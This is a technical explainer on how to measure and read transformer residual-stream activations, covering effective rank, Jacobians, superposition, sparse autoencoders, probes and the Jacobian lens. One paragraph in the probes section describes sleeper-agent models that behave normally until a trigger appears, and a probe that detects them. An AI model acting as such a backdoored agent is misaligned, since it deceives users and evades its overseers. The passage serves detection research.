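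The 90% figure doesn't always hold either. Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 990 for the residual stream of Qwen3 4B, which is 39% of its width of 2,560. In Qwen3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the effective rank was 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code. A single direction with extremely high variance could produce such low values even with the plain formula. In the worked spectrum, that direction would need to hold about 98.6% of the variance to lower the effective rank to 39% of the width.

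#### Participation ratios near the prediction

Guda compared 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. For each prompt, the analysis first removes the part of the activation along the predicted token's unembedding vector. It then runs PCA on the rest and keeps a small group of the highest-variance components, using the participation ratio to determine how many. A second PCA selects another group in the same way, and everything else forms the remainder.

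The prompts were 14 questions with one-token answers, each phrased 16 ways. In ten instruction-tuned models, the participation ratio averaged 4.0 for the first group and 10.5 for the second. Neither ratio grew with the model's width. On 96 openings of stories and other open-ended texts, the average for the first group rose to 13.6, and individual models ranged from 5.9 to 23.4. The same models therefore used more dimensions when the prompts differed more.

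The participation ratios are small partly because of the method, since a group with four components can't have a ratio above four. Guda correctly replies that the method would have kept more components if the variance had been spread more evenly. The results show that a few directions dominate the differences among these prompts.

The remainder covers thousands of directions but has a participation ratio of only 33 to 65. By the formula above, 224 independent samples could have given a value of about 212, so the sample size doesn't fully explain the low ratio. But 224 samples are too few to measure a dimension in the thousands, and 16 phrasings of one question are far from independent. Guda's conclusion that extra width adds room without adding effective dimensions holds at most for small, controlled sets of prompts.

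Directions with low variance can also be important. Guda found that disrupting the low-variance remainder damages the model's output, although each of its directions has little effect on the predicted token. The unembedding vector of that token was nearly perpendicular to the main variance directions, at an average angle of about 84° on the 14 questions. Two unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular anyway, so the angle is weak evidence that the model has learned to keep them apart. It does show that ranking directions by variance would put the one that determines the next token far down the list.

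#### Falling local dimension and rising global rank

Gupta and Shenk gave seven models short sentences about decisions, such as saving money "this afternoon" or "in five years". The local dimension of the activations for short-term sentences fell between the first and last thirds of the network, from 15.1 to 9.9 in Pythia 12B and from 12.1 to 10.4 in Llama 3.1 8B. They report a fall in five of the seven models, but the trend is clear in only four. In the fifth, Qwen3 14B, the correlation between depth and local dimension is −0.05.

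The rise in effective rank over the same layers does not contradict this. If a model added higher frequencies to the cosine curve above at each layer, the activations would spread over more directions, but a single number would still determine each activation. Tight clusters whose centres move apart in many directions would have the same effect.

In the same data, the participation ratio drops to nearly 1 in the middle layers of most of the models, while TwoNN gives 10 or more. A strong constant vector would explain this, since Gupta and Shenk's formulas use the singular values of the activation matrix without centring it first. A few spike tokens could also be responsible. In either case, the low participation ratio would not mean that the activations form a line.

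Their data also show how strongly the measured dimension can depend on the inputs. For one set of prompts that don't mention or imply any time horizon, the local dimension in the Qwen models was about 2 when the sentences were incomplete and 12 to 14 when they were complete. The incomplete prompts are fragments such as "The individual is", and the 7,064 prompts contain only 711 distinct fragments, so the value of 2 reflects this set of fragments more than the models' capacity.

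How dimension changes with depth also depends on the task and on where the activations are measured. Joshi and colleagues gave 28 open models multiple-choice questions and recorded activations at the last token. Across the layers, the local dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose to a peak and then fell, while that of the residual stream changed more gradually. In most models, the peak was close to the layer where projecting the activation onto the vocabulary began to give a confident answer. The rise and fall agrees with Gupta and Shenk's results for Qwen3 4B and 8B, where local dimension is highest in the middle third of the layers, but not with their results for other models, where it declines from the start.

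### Attention outputs and dead latents

Wang and colleagues focused on the vectors that attention blocks add to the residual stream. In three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of these outputs was between about 2,350 and 2,650, or 57% to 65% of the width. For feed-forward outputs, it was usually close to 90% of the width. Five separate samples of 10 million tokens gave the same effective rank to within about one dimension.

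The output matrix of the attention block accounts for much of the reduction. The block joins the results of all its heads into one vector z and multiplies it by this matrix, W. The variance of the output along a direction e is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e \cdot Wz) = \lVert W^{\top}e \rVert^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\hat v \cdot z), \qquad \hat v = \frac{W^{\top}e}{\lVert W^{\top}e \rVert}.$$

The first factor depends only on the matrix. The second is the variance of the heads' results along v̂, a direction the matrix determines. Wang and colleagues found that the decline for the weakest output directions comes mainly from the first factor. They suggest that the heads write to overlapping subspaces. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, which can fill 4,096 dimensions only if none overlap, so any overlap leaves some directions weak or unused.

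They also tested how many directions the model needs. At the middle layer, they projected the activations onto the strongest n components and measured how much of the loss caused by setting the activations to zero this recovered:

$$\text{fraction recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Recovering 99% took 39.1% of the dimensions for attention outputs, 95.3% for feed-forward outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream (about 3,970 of 4,096). The test adds directions in order of variance, so a different order might reach 99% with fewer, but the result shows that many low-variance directions affect predictions. If an attention block writes mostly to part of the space, then the embeddings, feed-forward blocks and other layers' attention blocks must help fill the rest.

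#### The link to sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Each direction has a latent, a number that sets how much of the direction to use. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it never activates across 10 million tokens. In a published collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, they noticed that dead latents were most common where effective rank was low, which was in the attention outputs of every layer and the feed-forward outputs of the last two.

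They then trained their own autoencoders. The table gives the percentage of dead latents for a dictionary of 32,768 directions when the autoencoder may use 32, 64 or 128 directions per token.

| Activations | Effective rank (plain) | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
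| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In every layer, attention outputs have more dead latents than the residual stream. But effective rank can't fully explain how many latents die. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 differ by less than 1% in effective rank, yet with 32 active latents, 45.7% of the latents are dead in one layer and 0.3% in the other.

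Training normally starts from random directions spread over the whole space. To match them to the activations, Wang and colleagues projected the starting directions onto the 768 strongest components of the attention output. With 50 active latents, this cut the number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4 out of 32,768 and lowered the reconstruction error by about 5%. Projecting onto a random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit depends on choosing the directions in which the activations vary.

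With about a million latents, 87% were dead under ordinary training. The new starting directions reduced this share but still left many dead. Getting below 1% also required a different optimiser, SparseAdam. Adam's running averages go out of date while a latent is inactive, which can cause a harmful jump when it next activates. SparseAdam updates the averages and weights only for active latents.

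The method made little difference in the residual stream, where fewer latents die anyway. It also failed to help when training began with many active latents and gradually reduced their number, apparently because the directions drifted out of the subspace early on. These experiments show that the starting directions affect how many latents die, but not that low effective rank itself causes the deaths, and Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as unresolved. The new method produced more usable latents, but in blind ratings of a sample, they were about as easy to interpret as latents from ordinary training.

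### Sensitivity and the Jacobian bottleneck

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how small changes to an activation travel through later layers. Their tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation on arrival at layer ℓ. Multiplying a small change in $h_\ell$ by this matrix gives the resulting change in $h_{\ell+1}$. To follow the change through several layers, one multiplies their Jacobians together.

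In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of the Jacobian was about 436 for the last layer and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. Both figures use the squares of only the 512 largest singular values, so the value for a single layer couldn't have exceeded 512.

Much of this collapse results from training. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the effective rank across all layers was about 326 before training and 42 at the end of pretraining. The collapse also depends on how the trained matrices combine stretching and shearing. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but it stretches one direction about tenfold and shrinks another to about a tenth. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the shearing part from every layer of Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Replacing the shearing part with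 random numbers of the same overall size raised it to 216.

They conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end, and that this limits how many independent features the model can carry from the embedding to its prediction. The measurement does not support such a strict limit. Suppose each of 32 layers multiplied the same direction by 1.2 and left the other 4,095 unchanged. That direction would end up 342 times as strong as the others, and the squared effective rank of the product would be only 1.5, even though every other direction arrived intact. A low effective rank shows that some small changes grow far more than others, but they may all still reach the end.

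The Jacobian also describes a function only near a particular activation. For example, if a function keeps the largest of 4,096 coordinates and sets the rest to zero, its output near any given input responds to one coordinate, so its Jacobian has rank one. But the largest coordinate can differ between inputs, so over many inputs the outputs can occupy all 4,096 directions. Averaging the Jacobians over inputs doesn't solve the problem. The calculation that gave 7.1 multiplies averaged Jacobians from successive layers, and the result need not equal the Jacobian for any actual input or the average of the products computed separately for each input.

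The set-up also leaves out the text around the token. Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran each block on that token alone. Attention could read only the token itself, so the measurement excludes the token's effect on later tokens and changes in what it reads from earlier ones.

These limits help reconcile the figure of seven with Wang and colleagues' finding that the residual stream needs almost 97% of its dimensions. The projection test removes whole directions for every token in a large sample, and a direction counts as useful if it improves the predictions anywhere in that sample. The Jacobian shows which tiny changes to particular activations grow most. Llama could therefore respond strongly to only a few directions at a time and still need thousands over a whole corpus.

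### Choosing a measure

The participation ratio is the right measure for checking whether a few directions dominate the variance, such as before comparing activations by cosine similarity. If it is low, it makes sense to look for outliers before drawing conclusions about how many dimensions the model uses. The squared effective rank is less sensitive to the strongest direction but still gives little weight to weak ones.

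The plain effective rank is better for judging how much of the space contains appreciable variation, as in Wang and colleagues' work on dead latents. To measure how far the activations can be compressed, one should choose the number of components by testing how discarding the rest affects the model's loss. Choosing it by share of variance can mislead, because components with little variance may still affect predictions.

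TwoNN works well for questions about a controlled set of inputs, such as how many independent factors distinguish the prompts of one task. Its result applies only to that set and doesn't give the dimension of the residual stream in general. Finding which small changes would alter the output for a particular text requires the Jacobian for that text, including the effects that pass through other tokens.

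None of these measures gives the number of features, because a space with d dimensions can contain more than d overlapping feature directions. Even knowing the effective rank exactly would not be enough to determine how many properties of the text the activations represent.

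## Storing more features than there are coordinates

A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular feature directions. A model can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps cause errors when later layers read the features, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

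### The additive model

Let f be the list of m feature values for one token, most of them zero, and let $w_i$ be the direction of feature i. The activation is

$$h = Wf = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i w_i,$$

where the matrix W has d rows and m columns, one column for each feature direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that only this last step has to be linear. The features themselves, such as a passage being in French, can depend on the text in very complicated ways.

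In the toy model of width four, the directions for French and quotation marks were (½, −½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, ½, −½). Adding six more features gives eight directions, which are all the vectors of the form (½, ±½, ±½, ±½). If French has a value of 4 and quotation marks a value of 2, only two of the eight entries of f are non-zero. The activation is still (3, −1, 3, 1), which has no zeros, so a few active features can produce a fully dense vector.

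The dot products with the French and quotation-mark directions are still 4 and 2. But the directions (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½) both give 3, although their features are silent (have a value of zero). This error is interference. For directions of length one, the reading of feature i is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j,$$

and the sum on the right is the interference. Here it's so large that two silent features look stronger than quotation marks.

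### Interference at width 4,096

Overlaps are much smaller in a wide space. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 1/64 at a width of 4,096. If k features are active with a value of 1, each adds or subtracts about 1/64 when an inactive feature is read. These contributions partly cancel because their signs are random, so the total typically has a magnitude of √k/64, which is about 0.11 for 50 active features and 0.35 for 500.

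The table shows the results of counting a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, assuming 100,000 silent features and approximately Gaussian interference.

| Active features | Typical interference | Silent features that look active | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.3 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.16 | 69 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1,200 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 7,600 | 38 |

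Sparsity makes it possible to store more features than there are coordinates, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the activation and so can't interfere with other features. The total number of features matters much less than the number active at once. With 50 active features, increasing the number of inactive features from 100,000 to a million would raise the number wrongly read as active from about 0.3 to about three, and a slightly higher threshold would remove most of these errors.

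Normalisation scales the active features and the interference by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. With 50 active features, the normalised copy that a block reads has a value of about 9 for an active feature and typically about 1 in magnitude for a silent one. With 500, the value for an active feature falls to about 2.9, while the interference stays at about 1.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this reasoning into a guarantee. Suppose the directions are random, there is no other noise, and k features are active with values no larger than 1. Every reading is then within ε of the true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

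$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

A width of 4,096 is enough to keep the error below 0.5, with a failure probability of 1%, for 30 active features out of 100,000 or 26 out of a million. The table's criterion is looser, since its first row implies a false alarm on about one token in four.

### How little the directions can overlap

A model learns its feature directions, so it might find some that overlap less than random ones. The Welch bound shows that there is little to gain on average. Whenever there are more directions than dimensions, at least one pair must satisfy

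$$|w_i \cdot w_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}.$$

For 100,000 directions at a width of 4,096, the right-hand side is 0.0153. This is also a lower bound on the root mean square overlap over all pairs, and random directions come close to it, at 0.0156. Their most similar pair would overlap by about 0.1, which is much further above the bound. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that all pairs can have the same minimal overlap only if there are at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, which is about 8.4 million at this width.

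Allowing somewhat larger overlaps makes room for far more directions. An argument about random directions in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) implies that about 600 quadrillion could fit at a width of 4,096 without any two overlapping by more than 0.2. The number of features that a model can read may be far smaller, because overlaps can add up. If 50 active features each overlapped with the same silent feature by 0.2, all with the same sign, the silent feature would have a reading of 10.

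### Why the decoder matters

A feature can be read along a different direction from the one the model writes it along. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading them with (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) gives both values exactly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. This always works if no feature direction is a linear combination of the others, so overlap alone need not cause errors.

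When there are more features than dimensions, linear readouts cannot be exact for every combination of feature values. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Their directions are 1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is active independently with probability p and has a value of 1 when active.

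A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and both appear inactive. If p is 1%, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder for the first feature is p + h/2, which gives about 0.5 when only the first feature is active and about −0.5 when only the second is. It explains half of the first feature's variance, however rare the features are.

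The same thing happens at full size. If m features vary independently and by equal amounts, the best linear decoder explains an average of d/m of their variance, which is about 4% for 100,000 features at a width of 4,096. Yet in the table, a simple threshold correctly identifies nearly all of them when 50 are active. Each feature is active on only one token in 2,000, so its variance is smaller than that of the faint interference present on every token. The threshold removes this interference, which a linear decoder can't do. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect a property) does not show that the feature is absent.

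Nonlinear decoding also has limits. Suppose three features are stored in a plane with directions 120° apart. If only one is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors add up to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one where no feature is active.

#### How the required width grows

How wide a layer must be depends on the decoder and on how reliable the decoder has to be.

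| Decoder | Has to work for | Width grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear readout per feature | every combination of k active features | k² log m |
| One fixed linear readout per feature | a given combination, with high probability over random directions | k log m |
| Sparse optimisation | every combination of k active features | k log(m/k) |

Garg and colleagues proved the first result, in which the required width grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at the same time but only logarithmically with the total number of features. They also proved that no choice of feature and reading directions can do much better. At a width of 4,096, their construction guarantees errors below 0.5 for any four active features out of 100,000. Vompa's guarantee can cover 30 features because it allows rare combinations to fail.

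Adding an offset and a ReLU to each linear readout doesn't substantially improve the worst case. A ReLU can remove small errors, but it never reverses the order of two readings. If a feature has a higher reading on an input where it is inactive than on one where it is active, the ReLU can't correct the mistake.

Sparse optimisation considers all the features together and searches for a small set whose weighted sum equals the activation. In the eight-feature example, the only pair that produces (3, −1, 3, 1) is French with a value of 4 and quotation marks with a value of 2, so the search succeeds where separate dot products failed. Finding the smallest set is slow in large problems, so the usual method instead minimises the sum of the absolute feature values, which gives the same answer if W meets certain conditions.

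A transformer may be able to run this kind of iterative decoder over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement such decoders, so a model could use features that no single linear readout would recover.

### Storing features and computing with them

Computing a new feature from stored ones takes more resources than storing it. For example, a new feature might be active when the text is both French and inside quotation marks. If the features for French (f₁) and quotation marks (f₂) are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute the new feature as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both are active. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so giving every pair its own neuron quickly becomes impractical.

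In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show that each neuron can help detect many pairs of features. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with an offset of −1, so it responds only when at least two of its features are active. To check whether French and quotation marks are both active, one averages the neurons connected to both. If both are active, all of these neurons respond. If French is active with a third feature instead, only the few neurons also connected to that feature respond, so the average stays low.

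When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, although the number of feature pairs grows as the square of that number. This scaling doesn't give a practical estimate for real models. For the case where each input has its own coordinate, Shi and colleagues calculate that a logarithmic factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

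With a fixed number of features active at once, a layer can store a number of features that grows exponentially with its width d. But Adler and Shavit, whose proof Shi and colleagues review, show that a network of fixed depth and precision can produce at most about d²/log d outputs if it must be able to perform any task from certain families, such as computing a chosen list of ANDs. So even if the residual stream has room for a feature, the model may lack the weights to compute it.

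Interference also limits computation. Hänni and colleagues prove that if a readout separates a feature's active and silent states by only a tiny margin, the AND of two such features may remain unreadable even after another feed-forward block. Later layers need features that can be read with a larger margin.

### Why density is not evidence of superposition

A single feature can produce a dense activation, because nearly every direction is non-zero in every coordinate. A dense activation therefore does not show that the model stores many features in each coordinate.

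Features with perpendicular directions can also produce dense activations. For example, four features could have the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Every coordinate would then respond to all four features, making it polysemantic (responsive to several unrelated properties). Because the directions are perpendicular, a dot product with each one recovers that feature's value without interference from the others. A model with 4,096 perpendicular features in 4,096 dimensions could have dense activations, polysemantic coordinates and a high effective rank without superposition.

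Superposition doesn't require dense activations either. Two features with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0) share a dimension, and any activation made from them has at least three zeros. Since blocks write to every coordinate of the residual stream, we should expect dense activations whether or not a model uses superposition.

Polysemantic feed-forward neurons don't by themselves show superposition, even though neurons have a privileged basis. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights had assigned several features to the same neuron, and training never separated them. Shi and colleagues also report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

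*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlaps between feature directions, which do not change when the axes rotate. A set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can recover all of them to a stated accuracy. Two overlapping features in a very wide space can satisfy this definition, so showing that a model stores more features than it has dimensions also requires counting the features the decoder recovers.

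#### Superposition and composition

People often call a representation "distributed" when it spreads an object over several units. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses coloured shapes to distinguish two meanings of the word, composition and superposition. A compositional code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square activates two units. A code in superposition can assign every coloured shape its own pattern across a few shared units, and "green" then need not correspond to any unit or direction.

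Four units that can each be on or off have 16 possible patterns. They can represent four features that occur in any combination, or 16 objects that occur one at a time. These two strategies compete for the same patterns, because four features that combine freely use all 16. If most combinations never occur, the unused patterns are available for other features, so a model with sparse features can use both strategies.

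### Superposition in small trained networks

Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022 to show that training can produce superposition, which they believed nobody had unambiguously demonstrated in a neural network. They generated artificial features that were zero with a chosen probability and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. A small network compressed 20 of them into five numbers and then tried to rebuild them:

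$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wf + b).$$

Here b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimised the squared errors, weighted so that each feature counted 0.7 times as much as the one before.

Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were usually active. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, often in pairs with opposite directions. Negative offsets removed small positive interference but also reduced the values of active features. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" what their results implied for real networks.

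Features in real text are also far from independent. Prieto and colleagues trained a similar network on passages from Wikipedia, with 10,000 features, each indicating whether a given word was present. When the network had few dimensions or was trained with weight decay, related words received similar directions, and the directions for the months formed a circle.

In that network, "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so the presence of one raises the reading of the other. This interference usually makes the reading more accurate because the words often occur together. Overlap also reduces the total squared weight, from about 10,000 when every word has a separate direction of length one to about one unit per dimension when the network stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence. The same overlaps could cause errors in an unusual phrase, such as Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

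The estimate of √k/64 therefore doesn't carry over directly to a language model. Related features may interfere much more than random ones, and the interference may help or harm depending on the text.

### Evidence from language models

Liu, Liu and Gore link superposition to scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models as they grow. They trained a modified version of the 2022 toy model and adjusted the weight decay to control how many features it stored. When it stored only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how quickly feature frequencies declined. When it stored all the features, the loss came mainly from their squared overlaps, which are about 1/d for a model of width d, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for many frequency distributions, but not for very uneven ones.

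They then examined four families of open models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. After they subtracted the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, the rest fell as d to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

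The overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a vocabulary far larger than the width forces an average squared overlap of nearly 1/d or more. The measurement mainly shows that the unembedding vectors are spread out fairly evenly, and it doesn't cover features in the middle layers. The match in the loss is more informative, but wider models in these families are also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of depth could follow a similar curve, and they don't separate the effects of width and depth.

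Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, look for traces of superposition in a model's weights. If features overlap in two successive layers, the effective weights between them include accidental connections as well as useful ones. In toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training runs with two different random seeds produced similar useful weights but unrelated accidental ones. Anthropic had earlier seen a similar pattern when comparing two small language models.

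That similarity is suggestive, and Olah and colleagues call their note very preliminary. The comparison used features from sparse autoencoders, so flaws in those features could explain some of the apparently accidental connections.

### What would count as direct evidence

The residual stream of a model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. To test directly whether a single layer stores more features than that, researchers would have to define more than 4,096 properties of text in advance and show that one type of decoder can recover all of them from that layer on new text. The properties would also have to be sufficiently independent. If 5,000 properties were all combinations of the same 1,000, the layer could store those 1,000 along perpendicular directions.

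Even this would not show that the model uses the features. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide untrained layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND of its sparse inputs readable. Researchers would therefore also need to change individual features and check that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Interference provides another test, because errors in reading a feature should depend on which other features are active and how much their directions overlap with its own.

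Performing better than a model without superposition could is also not enough to show that a network computes more functions than it has neurons. In an example from Shi and colleagues' survey, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the training target had unintentionally mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

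Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the mixing and penalised the fourth power of the errors instead of the square, which gives large errors much more weight. This time the features shared neurons, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. When they transferred one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. This is direct evidence of computation in superposition, but in a network whose features they had chosen themselves.

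In a language model, researchers first have to discover the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) suggests how the right set of directions might stand out. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most K features and the text contains a sufficiently rich variety of combinations. Then any set with fewer directions than the true set that still reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least 2K features for some activations. The true set would therefore need unusually few features per activation for its size, although the theorem applies only if the reconstruction is exact.

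## Reading a dense activation directly

An analyst can read a dense activation by taking its dot product with the right direction, which works equally well whether or not the vector contains zeros. Finding that direction is the hard part, and the stored coordinates give little help.

### Single coordinates

In the toy model of width four, values of 4 for French and 2 for quotation marks gave the activation (3, −1, 3, 1). The first coordinate is half the French value plus half the quotation-mark value. A French value of 6 with no quotation marks would also make it 3.

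Ablating a coordinate, which means setting it to zero and checking how the model's output changes, doesn't isolate a single direction either. Without its first coordinate, the activation is (0, −1, 3, 1). The French reading falls from 4 to 2.5, and the quotation-mark reading falls from 2 to 0.5. The readings along the two remaining perpendicular directions, (½, ½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, −½, −½), go from 0 to −1.5. If the output changes, any of these four shifts could be responsible. Subtracting 4 times the French direction from the original activation instead gives (1, 1, 1, −1), which has a French reading of 0 and leaves the other three readings unchanged.

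In a normalised activation of width 4,096, a typical coordinate is about 1 in size and contributes about 1/64 to the reading of a feature with a random direction. Removing it shifts the readings of all such features only slightly. Removing an outlier coordinate has a much larger effect, partly because it changes the length by which the model normalises all the others.

### Probes

A linear probe reads a property from an activation h by computing w · h + b, with weights w and offset b fitted to labelled examples. It can use every coordinate at once, so it doesn't need a sparse code.

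Barez and colleagues describe a case in which this worked very well. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. To get the probe's direction, they took the average activation after questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and subtracted the average for those answered "no". The input with the trigger scored higher than the input without it in over 99% of pairs. The examples used to fit the probe didn't need to contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two groups of activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. The probe is therefore useful as an alarm, but its success doesn't show that its direction represents danger.

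Wide activations also make it easy to fit a probe to meaningless labels. At a width of 4,096, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 activations into any two groups, so its accuracy must be measured on new examples. That accuracy can still mislead if the probe has memorised which words have which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of a second probe trained on random labels.

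A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the property. Later layers may never read information left over from an earlier computation. Amnesic probing tests for this by removing the part of the activation along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and checking whether the model performs worse.

The test is harder to interpret when features overlap. In the earlier example, the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the weights (1, −0.75) read the first one exactly. If only the first is active, with a value of 1, the activation is (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction changes it to (0.36, 0.48), which is exactly what the second feature would produce with a value of 0.6. Any drop in performance could come from this false signal rather than the loss of the first feature. If performance doesn't drop, the model may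 have had another copy of the information.

A probe can only find a property that the analyst has thought of and can label. Anything else in the activation stays hidden.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens and the tuned lens both describe an activation using tokens from the model's vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It works reasonably well in late layers but worse in earlier ones, where the model may represent the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Because of this training, it tends to show the eventual answer instead of the intermediate steps.

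Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses cause and effect instead of a trained match. For an activation at layer ℓ and token t, they compute how a small change would alter the final-layer activation at that token and at every later one. They then average these Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

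$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The result is one matrix for each layer, with d rows and d columns. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix, normalise the result, apply the unembedding matrix and rank the tokens by score:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

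The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix. The two can rank tokens differently. Suppose the residual stream has width two and later layers, on average, swap its coordinates. If two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logit lens ranks the first token higher for the activation (3, 1). The Jacobian lens first turns the activation into (1, 3), so it ranks the second token higher, and this is the token the activation would promote.

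Averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that text. The average keeps the model's more general tendency to output the word at some point. Unlike the Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts measured, these Jacobians include effects that pass through attention to later tokens.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the top words changed with depth from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to the next piece of that word.

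Each token has its own direction in the stream, a row of $W_U J_\ell$ called its J-lens vector, and the token's score depends on the dot product of the activation with that vector. The lens therefore acts like a set of linear probes, one per vocabulary entry, that need no labelled examples. Because the directions overlap, related words tend to appear together in the list of top-scoring tokens. After the model had read only "shark", the list also contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

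### A sparse part of a dense stream

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so they may span the whole stream, and an activation can have many decompositions into them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity, as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with positive weights, where k is usually no more than 25. A search procedure finds the sum that best approximates a given activation. The rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

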